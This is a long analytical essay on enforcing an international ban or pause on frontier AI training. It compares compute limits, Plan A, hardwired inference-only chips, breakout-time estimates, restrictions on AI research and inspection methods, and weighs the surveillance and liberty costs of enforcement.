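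The missing 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that China has about 1.12 million chips, fewer than ChinaTalk's count, and 1.5% of that would be about 17,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, some 200 times the draft treaty's limit. That would be a flagrant breach of the treaty, but it might matter less under Plan A, which would allow lawful projects to train far larger models. Plan A's margin of safety depends on the planners being right about how much compute a decisive advantage requires.

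*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but gives no procedures for deciding what to do next. If auditors found a disputed training run, for example, the two governments would still need a way to settle whether it should stop. The monitoring equipment is also unfinished, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare.

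In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic said that controls on giant data centres would not prevent extinction if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms. Even if the two governments kept such an algorithm from the public, each could run it without the other knowing, so the deal could still fail.

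### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, Fithian among them, published a working paper proposing a pause enforced through chip design. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these chips might run only approved models. In the most rigid version, the manufacturer would build one model's design and weights into the circuits.

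Such chips already exist, but few customers want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. The professors point out in Mint that a pause would make these chips a better investment, because the model would stay current for longer. As factories produced more inference-only chips, owners would retire their old training-capable ones, though some could remain in internationally governed research centres for work that scientists declared openly.

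This could eventually make a sudden violation much harder. Under the draft treaty, a government that expelled the inspectors could start training on the chips it already had. After several years of a hardwired pause, most of its chips would be impractical for training, so it would have to make new ones first. If governments had also dismantled the chip factories, the delay could reach the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect.

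The early years would be more dangerous, since inspectors would still have to monitor millions of training-capable chips with tools that are not yet reliable. Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training would help inspectors, because a cheat would have to divert 100,000 or more chips for months while pretending they were doing ordinary paid work. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

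The proposal aims for about ten years and concedes that it could fail if governments lose patience with the agreement or do not find enough of the existing chips. It also expects the developers of approved models to become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. Inference-only chips could still run AI systems that do research, and Barnett warns that such systems might quickly find better algorithms without new training. Anyone with access to old chips could then use those algorithms to train a stronger model.

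### Limits set by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules. An AI agreement could start in the same way, by choosing how much warning governments need and then setting limits that provide it. If the forbidden system requires a further *C* operations of training, and a violator controls *N* chips that each perform *r* useful operations a second, the breakout time is roughly

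*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*).

Suppose superintelligence needed another 10^28 operations and a state could use 100,000 H100-equivalents. Training would take about eight years if methods did not improve. With a million chips, it would take less than ten months. Governments could lengthen the training time by reducing the number of chips that any one party could seize, or by lowering the capability of the most advanced permitted model, so that a violator would need more training to reach superintelligence.

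One version of this design would aim for two or three years of warning, hoping to give governments at least one year even if the estimate were badly wrong. It would tighten the limits whenever a better training method leaked. It might also require developers to delete some existing models, although rivals could not be sure that they had.

The comparison with Iran also makes *C* look simpler than it is. Inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence. Each more capable model may also help researchers build the next one, whereas a partial stock of uranium does not help them design better centrifuges, so the last part of an AI breakout could be the fastest.

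In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how the warning time might change during a pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both stop. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so after two years the same secret project would take 5.74 months.

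A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and a country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it places on the agreement. Gan's example reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the warning time has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, still short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause would have to last. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

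These dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains and costs, and Gan presents them as an illustration. More generally, inspectors can prevent all forbidden training and still lose warning time if they let owners accumulate chips capable of training. The hardwired pause addresses this by stopping the production of such chips.

The four designs make different compromises:

| | What it permits | What it forbids | What it assumes |
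|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Running existing models and small training runs | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Agencies can find existing chips, and limits on research hold |
| Plan A | Frontier training in audited sites, up to a shared ceiling | Training in secret or above the ceiling | The United States and China cooperate for about a decade, and hidden chips are too few to matter |
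| Hardwired pause | Running approved models, and declared research at special sites | Making chips that can train frontier models | Factories comply, and old chips stay under watch until their owners retire them |
| Breakout limits | Models and chip holdings that leave enough warning time | Anything that makes the warning time too short | Experts can estimate the time and governments will respond |

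### If training gets cheaper

All these designs weaken as training requires less compute. Scher and colleagues work from a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^22. The 16 chips that their proposed treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site could train it in about ten weeks. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, those chips could train the model in about a month after only one year of progress.

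Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor more people and smaller machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could still track new chips from the factory and control those at monitored sites. The search for hidden clusters would fail first, because a smaller cluster looks more like an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues fear that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

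Plan A has the same weakness. Alexander writes that a deal between rivals who distrust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because either side could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Its planners therefore want to finish the work of the pause within a decade or two. The professors writing in Mint likewise say that the length of a hardwired pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

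Chip controls might slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. One participant in the discussion of Plan A estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on scale. Scher and colleagues are unwilling to rely on this. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at once. A similar discovery could come with little warning. Their treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, because better methods could otherwise keep raising capabilities.

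## The case that a ban can work through people and organisations

A rule against research on algorithms has to act on the people who do the research and the organisations that pay them, because thinking of a better method requires no special material that a government could control. Governments already enforce many rules this way. Insider trading requires only a telephone and private knowledge, yet regulators catch people through bank records, colleagues who talk and firms that fear losing their licences.

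Frontier AI looks like a good target for such rules because building a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 listed 1,135, according to Scher and colleagues. Those people want salaries and careers, and their employers need investors, banks and paying customers, most of whom would presumably drop an illegal business.

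### Licences, lawsuits and reputations

A licensing law would require developers to get approval before they train or release a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare this with the approval American regulators require for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Banks and cloud companies could help enforce the law by asking to see the licence.

If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, investors and insurers have a financial reason to avoid reckless projects, much as the StarLink maize case frightened seed companies. Liability offers little protection against a catastrophe, however, because no company could pay for the damage. Barnett associates liability-based regimes with governments that will accept much less assurance that everyone is complying.

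Scientists can also restrain one another. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished result indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the basic science of fission was already public, and a bomb also required huge industrial plants, so secrecy was not the only obstacle.

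AI researchers have begun to call for restraint. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). When a researcher declines such work today, somebody else usually does it instead, but a law would bind that person too.

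### Which research would become illegal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train a model across scattered machines, outside monitored sites;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

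Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. An international office would sort the restricted work into projects that may continue under monitoring and projects that must stop. Governments could not fund, host or supervise prohibited projects, or allow anyone to teach or publish the results. The list of prohibitions is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would have to stop its own part.

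Scher and colleagues draw on several counts to estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this research. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of them are critical, and the head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge, but Scher and colleagues do not think inspectors would need to track them.

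The treaty's drafters suggest incentives as well as penalties for people who would lose their jobs. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminalisation would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold efficiency gain that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. But progress might slow less than that, because the few who carried on could be unusually able or have a government's support.

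### How inspectors would check on researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 methods in four groups. Within each group, it ranks them by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, without numerical scores.

| Target | Number of methods | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Secured offices without personal devices |
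| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

Whistleblowing is cheap and requires no new technology. The paper's model is an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that stop people reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. It does not include cash rewards, which Scher and colleagues worry could look like paying people to betray their countries.

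Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. If each of *n* participants independently has a probability *q* of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 2%, that chance is 98% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of ten. The real figures could be much lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest.

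Companies that declare their work would face closer checks. An AI system could read all their code and report only possible violations, such as a program that implements a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. It would be hard to prove that the system saw all the code and that nobody tricked it. Other methods give weaker evidence. Companies could submit signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions, but a competent cheat could find five people willing to sign. Polygraph results might prompt further investigation, though scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool.

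Reviewing training runs should catch some research that inspectors missed earlier. A secret group that discovers a better method on a small cluster will want a large one to exploit it. Inspectors would be monitoring most large clusters and could check that every run there used known or approved methods. These reviews would not cover a large data centre that inspectors have not found, which the paper describes as the hardest problem.

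Small experiments are hard to detect too. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that capacity outside a monitored site. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret group would still need more chips to learn which of its discoveries work at that scale.

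### Inspectors inside the companies

In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose a simpler arrangement they call whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would each let the other's inspectors work inside its leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but not change anything.

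Most AI companies already do much of the necessary monitoring by recording employees' screens and keystrokes and logging their experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and forbid agents to start training runs on their own. Because inspectors would see the data used in later stages of training, they could, for example, permit work on medicine while blocking work on general coding ability. These measures don't require tamper-proof chips or new cryptography.

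Companies would object to giving their secrets to a rival power. Choussat and Khoja reply that China and the United States can already steal most of them, because employees change jobs and talk, and state hackers are hard to keep out. The reply is more convincing for research methods than for customers' private messages. Stealing a secret also takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector would have it as soon as a colleague wrote it down.

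Inspectors also need to know which buildings to enter. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would use chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data, much as advocates of chip controls would. They suggest that if a country refused inspectors, its rival could restrict chip exports or sabotage the supply chain. Whole-lab inspection therefore needs no new monitoring devices, but it still relies on chips being scarce when a government hides a project or refuses access.

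### Published methods and unclear boundaries

Restrictions on research are meant to prevent further improvements in AI methods. They cannot erase the methods that thousands of people already know, but they do not need to for that purpose. Someone with enough chips could still train a stronger model using existing methods, so the draft treaty limits training as well. Barnett thinks chip limits would also need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

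A ban would also slow the research of those who defied it. They could not openly recruit, publish or share code, and anyone who published anyway out of conviction would identify themselves to investigators.

Defining the forbidden research is harder. A technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might also let a general-purpose model learn from less text. Scher and colleagues would have their international office rule on such cases, as an American agency does for nuclear secrets, and update the definition as the field changes. Researchers in sensitive areas might also have to register their plans in advance. That would prevent accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance. But reviewers would have to predict where a project will lead, which scientists themselves often cannot do.

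A rule with an unclear boundary can still be enforced, as many tax rules are, but it does more harm than a clear one because cautious researchers will abandon useful projects near the boundary. Scher and colleagues accept that the restrictions may have to be broad within AI and hope to keep the harm outside it negligible.

### Free-speech law

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat compulsory classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

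In the nearest precedent, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published the information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The government also had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas it would have only forecasts for superintelligence. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

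Licensing models is easier to defend in court. Courts accept licensing schemes that touch on speech if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. A model's weights may not count as speech. In a dispute over encryption software in the 1990s, a court protected code that a researcher had written for other people to read, but an appeals court did not extend this protection to code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights resemble the second kind of code, while training algorithms resemble the first. Even so, they warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint.

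These cases suggest that an American government would be on safer legal ground forbidding someone to train a model than forbidding them to explain how. It could also stop funding research without restricting anyone's speech. The draft treaty's ban on teaching and publishing is the part most likely to fail in court, but it would also be the main barrier to a good idea spreading once someone had it.

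### Secret state programmes

A government laboratory has no customers to lose, and its scientists may gain prestige from work that would disgrace them elsewhere. Licensing and lawsuits don't threaten it if the government that issues the licences and runs the courts is itself breaking the rule.

Foreign governments would then have to find out for themselves. Barnett notes that the small number of top researchers might help, because a rival's intelligence service could notice several leaving their jobs at once. The draft treaty adds challenge inspections, which require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But its governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

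States can also control researchers for the opposite purpose. China has begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, as The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports. The aim is to protect Chinese technology, but the policy suggests that a determined government can identify key AI staff and restrict what they do. A government running a forbidden programme could use the same power to keep potential whistleblowers at home, which is a weakness in the asylum plan.

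Researchers who can leave might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and the treaty's members would then have to fall back on sanctions or force.

### When AI does the research

All these methods lose some of their value if AI systems replace the people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

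Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Short tasks are also easier to automate than judging which research is worth doing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats.

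AI development therefore still depends on people, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki expects there will eventually be "a whole research lab in a data center", with a handful of people doing what now takes a large organisation.

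A project with only a handful of people would be hard to inspect, because inspectors would have few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers. An AI system doing the research has no payroll record or passport. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* does identify one advantage for inspectors, who could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people. They could scan everything a model reads and writes for signs of forbidden research, although users might disguise the work.

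But inspectors can scan only the chips they know about, and running a model takes relatively few. The paper's suggested first line of defence is to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of research skill. Judging by OpenAI's figures, such a rule would already come late, since a government that obtained the company's current agents could run them in secret whatever limits applied to new models. A secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but once AI can do the experts' work it will need only computing power.

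## The case that enforcement would cost too much liberty

Tracking chips, inspecting data centres and questioning researchers all give governments powers that they could use for other purposes. Some opponents of a ban accept that these powers might be enough to enforce one, but object that nobody should have them. People often confuse this objection with the claim that a ban is impossible. For example, Andreessen wrote that stopping AI would take a world government monitoring every computer. This describes how much liberty people would lose under a ban, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the world would get in return.

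### Nuclear weapons made from glass and batteries

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how much liberty enforcement might take away in an extreme case. He imagines that Leo Szilard discovers a nuclear bomb that needs no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that anyone can set off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

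In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard tries to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will speculate about the reason, and some will guess it. Spies will carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists will discover it independently. Confiscating the ingredients is hardly more effective, because no civilisation can do without metal, broken glass will lie about for years, and some people will hide their batteries. After a few cities have burned, governments turn to paid informers, house raids and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the other one law and order break down altogether.

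His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

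- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

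He thinks ending all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours abandoning particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Changing people's motives would help little, because a handful of attackers may be enough to cause disaster. He guesses that halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out.

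Bostrom illustrates what such policing could involve by describing a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would scan the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send police or a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

Even a ban on bombs made from glass and batteries might be enforceable if governments watched everyone all the time. When a weapon requires scarce materials, enforcing a ban costs less and restricts liberty less. Because uranium is hard to enrich, inspectors can watch enrichment plants and reactors and leave everybody else alone.

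AI does not fit the thought experiment very well, at least for now. Bostrom separates dangers that any individual could create from those that arise when a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something destructive. He puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with such a race. It might even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with tight control over their own people. He proposes effective global governance instead. If superintelligence takes 100,000 chips to train, inspectors would have to watch companies and governments, but private citizens would not need to wear surveillance tags.

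### Objections to the hypothesis

Bostrom writes that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because they are well known, and he gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh them. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for new dangers. Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, since nobody had shown him data to that effect. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend either. By one index of lethality per dollar, Sandberg rated an AK-47 rifle about level with a nuclear weapon. Figures on past weapons count against the claim that the danger is already growing, though they can't rule out a dangerous future invention.

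*Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, examines how governments have used emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of the country's surveillance still relies on its provisions. In response to the threat of nuclear war, the country gave the president sole authority to order a launch and greatly expanded military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organisations most likely to run it, such as armed forces and large technology companies, are the main creators of the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

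They do not conclude that bans are a mistake. They criticize researchers for dismissing outright bans and moratoriums as infeasible without good evidence, and for then recommending surveillance so that people can live with the technology. On this view, a ban that comes early enough is a way to avoid a surveillance state.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that a small security elite could claim to be protecting humanity while serving the interests of the most powerful states. Their concern is relevant to any AI treaty that the United States and China would run together.

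In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, because oppression radicalises its victims. His main example is fictional, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. If a fraction *f* of *N* people would attempt an attack, and the police stop a share *s* of the attempts, then about *Nf*(1 − *s*) succeed. The radicalising effect would therefore have to be large to cancel out the benefit of surveillance. If the police stop 90% of attempts, their methods would have to make would-be attackers ten times as common. Ćirković offers no estimate of the effect, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like Bostrom's tags might be necessary. He would first have experts map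 which technologies are dangerous, so that governments could steer away from those and leave the rest alone.

### Chips have more uses than uranium

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often draw with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without oppressing the public. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Once inspectors have made sure that it goes to power stations, nobody needs to know what customers do with the electricity. Chips are general-purpose, so one data centre may be running medical research, a retailer's accounts and a forbidden training run. To find the training run, an inspector has to learn something about what all the customers are doing.

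The adviser, an expert on the computations involved in training and inference, spent months looking for a way to identify or block only the most dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

Limits on the network between racks of chips partly achieve this, since they hinder large training runs without exposing what users type. But they also hinder harmless training, and they do nothing about dangerous models already trained. To stop people misusing a finished model, an inspector would need to see what they ask it to do. The adviser's objection is therefore much stronger against controls on how people use AI than against a limit on the size of training runs.

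The essay's other argument is that whoever runs the controls would decide who may use a resource on which more and more of the economy depends, and might use that position to stay in power permanently. The adviser thinks this danger is especially great while democracies are weakening, and that a permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that extinction would be better. The adviser therefore thinks severe controls would probably create more risk than they remove.

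A simple inequality shows what each side has to estimate. Suppose that controls lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*, and that tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. The controls are worth having if

*a* > *k* × *b*.

If the controls cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 8%, they are worth having unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as catastrophe. These percentages are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe will expect the controls to reduce that risk very little. Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to end in tyranny anyway will expect the controls to make tyranny less likely, and so to protect liberty too.

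### An itemised bill

Scott Alexander replied to such complaints in July 2026 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he defended Plan A and asked critics to look at its actual rules. Under the plan, governments would register and inspect chip factories, their customers and data centres, and would have to approve any resale of chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs. Either government would eventually be able to halt the chips.

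Alexander compares this with American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register, guard their stock and let inspectors in, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, and patients sometimes go without medicine, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 and the rules change little about life outside the pharmacy. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

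He then lists what he thinks Plan A's chip rules would cost in freedom:

- Regulation of the chip industry would go from about average for an American industry to stricter than in 95% of them.
- If production of consumer hardware were heading for twice its current level, governments might tax or cap it until manufacturers redesigned their chips so that they could not train AI.
- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

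The first item is a rough guess. Alexander estimated a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted estimated a rise from the 20th to the 95th.

He cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. At current rates of growth, production would not double until the mid-2030s. But the redesign might be harder than he suggests. Graphics and AI training both rely heavily on multiplying large grids of numbers, so manufacturers would have to make chips slow at that work or build into every computer some check on what its owner runs.

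Alexander concedes that ending the release of new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. No government can take such a model back once people have copies, but for the same reason nobody can add safeguards to it later. When the US government feared that people would use Anthropic's Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism, it temporarily banned the model until the company promised stronger protections. Those protections would have been useless if the weights had already been public.

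Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research instead of their weights, so that any rival with enough chips could build a comparable model. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Customers could then choose between suppliers, but they still couldn't run the best models on their own machines. Alexander recognizes that a less idealistic government might ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their research.

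Alexander's comparison with medicines probably makes enforcement look too easy. The rules for Xanax can work tolerably well even if some pills reach illegal buyers, but a ban on superintelligence might fail after one serious leak, so its enforcers would be tempted to go much further. He mentions the no-knock raids and street searches that followed the American ban on cocaine. The pharmacists' database also records individual patients, and the former adviser fears the same monitoring of chip customers.

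Alexander answers that people already tolerate a lot of monitoring. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that require chipmakers to check who their customers are, and hardly anyone protested. Months before a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report that user to the police. These examples show that Plan A's critics are inconsistent, but someone who dislikes the existing monitoring could reasonably object to Plan A too. Plan A would reduce some existing monitoring, because it asks companies not to store consumers' conversations with AI.

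Alexander's list also covers only Plan A. The stricter draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cost more.

### Who ends up with the power

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their treaty, since it would concentrate AI hardware in monitored sites and track researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards against such misuse. They also argue that an unchecked race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A halt would give societies time to decide who should hold such power.

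Alexander makes a similar case for Plan A. He expects the race to leave one company far ahead. That company might then merge with its government, come under its control or overthrow it. Plan A is supposed to produce 10 to 15 companies with about equally good AI, in three to five countries.

Their reply assumes that superintelligence is coming fairly soon and that its makers could control it. If it is a long way off, a treaty creates new powers now and prevents little. If its makers would lose control, nobody gains the unrivalled power that the argument warns about, although the loss of control is an even stronger reason for a ban. The treaty would also concentrate some power in the two governments that would first run its council, perhaps for decades.

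### How many people someone would have to watch

Much of the disagreement is about how many people and businesses the rules would cover. Alexander has in mind rules for factories and data centres, the former adviser means rules that cover the data centres' customers, and Andreessen means rules that cover every computer. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the rules broaden.

| Whom the authorities watch | Roughly how many | What they need to know |
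|---|---|---|
| Makers of advanced chips and memory | A handful of companies | How much they produce and who buys it |
| Large data centres | Hundreds of sites, perhaps more than 1,000 | How many chips they hold, and whether they are training models |
| Researchers able to advance frontier AI | Thousands or tens of thousands | What they are working on |
| Customers of data centres | Potentially anyone who uses online services | What they are computing |
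| Owners of ordinary computers | Billions | What their machines are doing |

A ban on frontier training could begin with the top three rows. How long it could stay limited to them depends on how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. If it keeps falling threefold a year, governments would have to cut the draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents to about five after one year to keep the same level of safety. The allowance would be fewer than two after two years and about a fifth of one after four, roughly the power of a high-end gaming card.

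Advocates of a ban acknowledge that it would restrict liberty. The *If Anyone Builds It* website proposes a limit of about eight H100s and a ban on research, and calls both regrettable. It argues that such a low limit would frustrate a few people with interesting projects, whereas a limit set too high could kill everyone. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000. But the site also says that AI will not always need enormous computing power, because people could study existing models and work out more efficient algorithms.

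This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They would limit what thousands of researchers may study in order to leave billions of computer owners alone. Someone who supports the ban but rejects limits on research in the name of free inquiry may have to accept far more surveillance later. In Bostrom's terms, cheaper training would take superintelligence from a danger that only a few powerful organisations can create to one much closer to the bomb made of glass and batteries.

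Bostrom notes that a reliable surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so governments that foresee needing such a system might want to prepare early. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but recognises that a later government could switch it on for its own ends, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require the consent of several independent bodies before anyone could use the system.

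Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether better design could produce surveillance that protects liberty. He is not at all sure that any benefit would justify living under Bostrom's system. Still, he observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and has seldom abused that knowledge. But Apple cannot imprison him. Nielsen leaves the design of a trustworthy system to future work.

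### Resilience and narrower controls

Most critics of severe controls would accept milder ones. The former adviser supports some export controls and rules requiring chip sellers to identify their customers. Transparency rules, such as Plan A's requirement that data centres publish the size of their training runs, would inform the public without stopping anyone's work. Bostrom also lists narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

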